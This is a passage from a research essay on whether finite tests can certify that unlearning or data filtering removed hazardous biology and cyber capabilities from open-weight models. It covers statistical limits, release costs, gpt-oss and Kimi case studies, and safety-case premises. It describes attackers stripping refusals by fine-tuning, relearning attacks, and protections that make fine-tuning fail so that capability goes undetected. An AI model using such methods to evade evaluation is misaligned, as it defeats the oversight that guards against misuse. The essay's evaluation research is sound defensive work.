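Neither Dorna and colleagues nor Lee, Kim and Jo scored forget quality. Chen and colleagues did include a KS test, along with a distance based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both compare M with a reference, and both were excellent at recognising open knowledge, with the two highest faithfulness scores of the 13 measurements (0.991 for the KS test and 0.934 for the Jensen–Shannon distance). They were mediocre at anticipating relearning, where they scored only 0.727 and 0.681.

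These are the measurements in the three comparisons closest to the divergences a certificate might use. For any two distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between TV²/2 and TV · ln 2, where TV is total variation, so it can't be small unless TV is fairly small too. None of the three comparisons scored KL in either direction, TV, max divergence or Le Cam deficiency. The oracle experiment is a counterexample to using forward KL alone when an attacker has the weights, but it doesn't show how well forward KL would rank a large collection of models. The case for reverse KL, TV and deficiency rests on what the theorems guarantee about outputs, not on a record of predicting recovery.

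Scoring methods on closeness to R can also reverse a ranking. When Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by forgetting and usefulness, GradDiff came first with 0.87. When they added a score for how closely membership tests on M matched those on R, GradDiff came last with 0.009, because it had made the forgotten answers far less likely than they would be under a model that never learned them. Neither ranking used recovery time, so neither shows which method an attacker would find hardest to undo.

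The most encouraging predictors of recovery involve examining the model's internals or attacking the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* measures residual knowledge in the model's internals, while Che, Casper and colleagues tried attacks on weights and activations. An evaluator who can run only a few attacks may therefore learn more from a short fine-tuning run than from many output scores.

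### From invented authors to hazardous knowledge

Most of this evidence comes from models with one to eight billion parameters and from facts about fictional people. Researchers taught the models those facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspected that facts taught this way are easier to remove, and the TRIAGE paper adds some support. On TOFU, most unlearning methods hardly changed TRIAGE's Fisher measure on the Llama models, but the same methods often changed it by several percent on WMDP. The two benchmarks may test different kinds of removal.

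Results for a method may not carry over to larger models either. RMU cut the eight-billion-parameter Llama's biology accuracy to 32.9%, but the same settings left a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 83.0%, slightly above its original 81.5%. Better settings might well have worked, but nobody could have predicted the failure from the Llama result.

The depth score's developers have tested it only on TOFU, with short factual phrases. They leave open how it would apply to long answers or multi-step reasoning, and writing an exploit or planning a laboratory procedure involves both.

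The choice of R could also distort this measurement for hazardous biology. In TOFU, the original model and R are fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, so their activations represent information in roughly the same way. An R for hazardous biology would probably come from a separate pretraining run on filtered text, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues. Two such models can store the same information in different directions, so copying activations from one into the other could ruin the answer even if both had learned it. The fall that is meant to show knowledge missing from R would partly reflect this mismatch.

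An evaluator could leave R out and copy only M's activations into the original model. This is reasonable because M began as a copy of the original. Lee, Kim and Jo found that this simpler version ranked the 150 TOFU models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. It can show which of two candidates has lost more, but without R it has no value that corresponds to never having learned the material, and so no natural threshold.

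## What can a finite test establish?

Every measurement in the benchmark comparisons comes from a limited number of questions, samples and training runs. An evaluator deciding whether to certify a model therefore needs a rule for what to conclude when a test finds no sign of the capability. A cautious rule is to assume the capability remains, and to reject that hypothesis only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true.

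The hypothesis that a capability remains needs a numerical threshold. For example, an evaluator could say that the capability remains if a stated attack succeeds in at least 1% of trials. The developer then has to reject that hypothesis, which takes more evidence than a small test can provide.

TOFU's forget quality instead starts from the hypothesis that M and R behave alike, and M passes unless the data contradict it. A test with fewer questions is less likely to detect a difference, so a developer could improve the score by running a smaller test.

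### No successes in 300 trials

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 trials the limit is 0.99%, just low enough to reject a success rate of 1%. In the running example, M, which gives the right answer with probability 0.01, would pass this test 4.9% of the time.

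An attacker whose chance of success is at most 1% per try could still be likely to succeed at least once in many tries. If an evaluator runs n trials and sees no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attacker's chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). This bound depends only on the ratio of the attacker's tries to the evaluator's trials.

| Evaluator's clean trials per attacker's try | Upper limit on the attacker's chance of success |
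|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An evaluator who draws 300 samples and finds no hazardous output can't rule out that an attacker who also draws 300 has a 95% chance of getting one. To show that an attacker who draws 1,000 samples has less than a 1% chance, the evaluator needs about 300,000 samples with no hazardous output.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the evaluator draws ten samples for each of 30 questions, and M answers any given question correctly either every time or never. The ten samples then repeat the same trial, so the test has 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the upper limit on the share of questions that M can still answer is 9.5%.

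In a relearning attack, each trial is a whole fine-tuning run, so the number of trials is usually tiny. Three runs with different random seeds and no success rule out only success rates above 63%. That limit covers only the attack tested and prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. It does not apply to a prompt an attacker has searched for, or to a different learning rate.

Requiring zero successes would also cause R, with its success rate of 0.001, to fail the 300-trial test 26% of the time through lucky guesses. If the test instead had 1,000 trials and allowed up to four successes, M would pass about 3% of the time and R would fail less than 1% of the time.

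### What a wrong decision costs

The usual 95% confidence level is a convention, and the right level depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose publishing the weights of a model that still has the capability does 100 times as much harm as holding back a model that has lost it. If q is the probability that the capability remains, the expected harm is 100q from publishing and 1 − q from holding back. The developer should therefore publish only if q is below 1/101, or about 1%.

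Suppose the evaluator starts from even odds, and that the attack succeeds in 1% of trials if the capability remains and never succeeds if it is gone. After 300 clean trials,

q = 0.049 / (0.049 + 1) = 4.7%.

Publishing then has an expected loss of 4.7, compared with 0.95 for holding back, so the developer should hold back even though the test passed at the usual 95% level. It would take 459 clean trials to justify publishing.

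This calculation assumes that the attack can reach the capability. If there is a 10% chance that the attack is too weak to find it, q is 12.6% after 300 clean trials and never drops below 9.1%, however many more the evaluator runs. Only a better attack could lower that limit. The evaluator could estimate the chance of a miss by attacking models with deliberately hidden knowledge, but by the same arithmetic, showing that the attack misses fewer than one such model in 100 would take about 300 models, with the knowledge recovered every time.

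A company that only hosts a model can monitor its use and withdraw it, so wrongly releasing it might be five times as bad as needless caution, instead of 100 times. The company should release the model if q is below 1/6, or 16.7%. The same 300 trials, with the same 10% doubt about the attack, would justify hosting the model but not publishing its weights.

### Which quantities can a test estimate?

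| Quantity | What a finite test can give |
|---|---|
| KL in either direction | An estimate of the average, which can miss rare texts |
| Total variation between whole answers | An estimate, usually too coarse for rare answers |
| Max divergence | A lower limit |
| δ, for a chosen ε | An upper limit of about 3/n if no sample exceeds the ratio |
| Le Cam deficiency | A lower limit from any guesser that beats chance |
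| Recovery time of the fastest attack | An upper limit |

KL divergence is the easiest to estimate because models output a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator samples texts from M or R, depending on the direction, and calculates the divergence at each position exactly, so only the choice of texts is random. But the two models must divide text into the same tokens, which rules out many stand-ins for R. Sampling can also miss rare but large differences. If M starts a hazardous answer once in 1,000 tries and differs from R by 100 nats over the rest of it, that answer adds 0.1 nats to the reverse KL, but a sample of 300 texts will contain no such answer 74% of the time. In that case, the evaluator would see only the slightly raised probability of the answer's first words.

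An evaluator who already has a hazardous answer in writing does not need to sample. One pass through each model gives the exact probability of that answer under the model, even if it is one in a billion. The ratio of the two probabilities is a lower limit on max divergence. Such checks cannot give an upper limit, however many are run, because an answer that nobody has scored could have a larger ratio.

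TV can also be written as an average over outputs from M:

TV = average of max(0, 1 − R(y)/M(y)).

In the running example, this quantity is 0.9 for the right answer and 0 for every wrong one. The right answer makes up 1% of M's outputs, so the average is 0.009. An evaluator with both models' probabilities can therefore estimate TV from samples, but 300 samples have a 5% chance of containing no right answer, in which case the estimate would be zero.

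An evaluator who sees only text can establish much less. Suppose M and R each choose evenly among a million possible answers. If the evaluator draws 300 samples from each, the two sets will probably have no answer in common, whether the models choose from the same million answers or from entirely different ones.

The (ε, δ) condition is easier to test than max divergence. If none of 300 samples from M has a ratio above e^ε, then δ is at most about 0.01 with 95% confidence. But repeated sampling may require δ to be as small as one in ten million, and showing that would take 30 million samples for each prompt.

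A test of deficiency can use the invented facts decided by coin flips. If a guesser using M's outputs gets 530 of 1,000 facts right, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 50.4%, and so that the deficiency is at least 0.004. If it gets 500 right, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 52.6%. That doesn't put an upper limit on the deficiency, because a better guesser might succeed more often.

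### When no reference model exists

All the divergences in the table need R, and nobody has trained an R for the largest models. Small stand-ins, like the models of O'Brien and colleagues, help only if their results carry over to the large model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

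OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in the training text for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Its o4-mini model, which had similar general ability and no such cut, provided a rough comparison. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained both not to refuse and found no clear difference in biology. This doesn't contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly all the hazardous documents their filter was built to find, because a model trained on 50 documents about a subject instead of 100 will probably still learn it.

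### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared two versions of a model at nearly full scale, as Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, the company removed cyber-related material from its training but kept general coding tasks, and compared it with a similar version trained with the cyber-related material included.

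Maier (2026) describes the test in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The model gets the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It succeeds if it can make the software run code of its choice within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives two other models' scores on the same test.

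| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest came from training on the remaining material, most likely because writing an exploit uses the same skills as other difficult programming.

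More attempts would shrink the gap further. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two versions would solve 96.4% and 99.1% of tasks within six attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the scores would probably rise less than that.

According to the Kimi announcement, the released model is K3 with further training, so it kept what K3 had already learned about security and isn't a true R. It still shows why R's incapacity has to be tested separately. Another model could have zero divergence from K3.1 Pro by every measure and solve 81% of these tasks. Moonshot says that it aims not to push the frontier of cyber capability with open weights, not that it has removed the capability. DeepSeek's higher score supports that more modest claim, at least among open models.

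### Tests before the weights are public

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss the most detailed public test of this kind. They played an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to bring refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges.

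The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the four main benchmarks and lower on the rest. The hacking version scored below o3 throughout. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" level, which in biology means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach that level either.

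This is a better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, and it doesn't need an R, because it compares the attacked model with a level of danger. But it leaves gaps. Without hints, every model scored zero on all five simulated networks, and if those five were a random sample of similar networks, five failures would rule out only a success rate above about 45%. Wallace and colleagues also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They point out that an attacker could make that many attempts when searching code offline but would risk detection on a live system, so the same success rate can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

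The largest gap concerns relearning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more than reinforcement learning did. They didn't try it, so their study provides little evidence of how quickly an attacker could restore what the filter removed.

Comparisons with other models also go out of date. NIST reports that in tests by the British and American government AI institutes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. A developer that promises only to stay behind the frontier can release a more dangerous model each time the frontier advances. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend judging absolute risk as well.

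The later *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning tests as a necessary step before an open release. It comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models. The framework sorts models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for staged or restricted release and a red zone for no release. A model is green only if modified versions would also be acceptably safe. The strongest attacker matters most here, because a well-resourced team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then through its online service, and as weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

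Tse and colleagues write that testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds. Treating tampering results as an upper bound is reasonable for attackers who can only send prompts, since changing the weights usually gets at least as much out of a model. For attackers who have the weights, simulated tampering gives only a lower bound, because a different attack may get more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more cautious and concludes that it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

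The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, sets a standard for how hard to look for capabilities. Developers of the most capable models should elicit capabilities at least as well as realistic misusers could, and the code lists fine-tuning among the methods. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab commits to choosing the most open form of release that its evidence supports, and to researching whether developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

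For hosted models, companies now rely more on controlling a capability than on showing that it is absent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block misuse, and monitoring as its measures. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the blocking and monitoring.

### Safety cases that argue inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and air traffic control. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases for AI would argue inability, meaning that the system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, and that this argument would fail once models crossed dangerous capability thresholds. A removal certificate is meant to make the inability argument usable again for a model that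 has crossed such a threshold.

*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks an inability argument into six premises:

- A red team (people who play the attacker) has found the ways in which users or the system itself could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them.
- It has designed proxy tasks that a system must be able to do in order to carry out those plans.
- The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
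- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
- The system will still fail after any learning or modification while it is in use.
- The red team is about as good at finding dangerous plans as the people and systems it stands in for.

The fourth premise is usually plausible for an ordinary model but becomes doubtful after a removal method is applied, because some of these methods work by making fine-tuning fail. A model protected by SpecDef would satisfy the third premise even with all its knowledge intact. An evaluator should therefore check the fourth premise on a model that has the same protection and is known to have the capability. The fifth premise is much harder to defend for published weights, which stay in use as long as anyone keeps a copy.

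A developer can also use how a model was built, rather than a test, to argue that it lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data show that it can't process audio. Filtered training data supports a weaker argument of the same kind, because a model can still work out some hazardous facts from harmless ones.

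*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies an established method for judging such arguments to a template for cyber inability, and notes that a typical case leaves some doubt even when much of it is well supported. If each of the six premises is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 74%. If one fails, the model may still be harmless, but the argument no longer shows that it is. To get the total doubt down to the 1% in the cost example, each premise would have to be about 99.8% certain, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that a red team had been imaginative enough.
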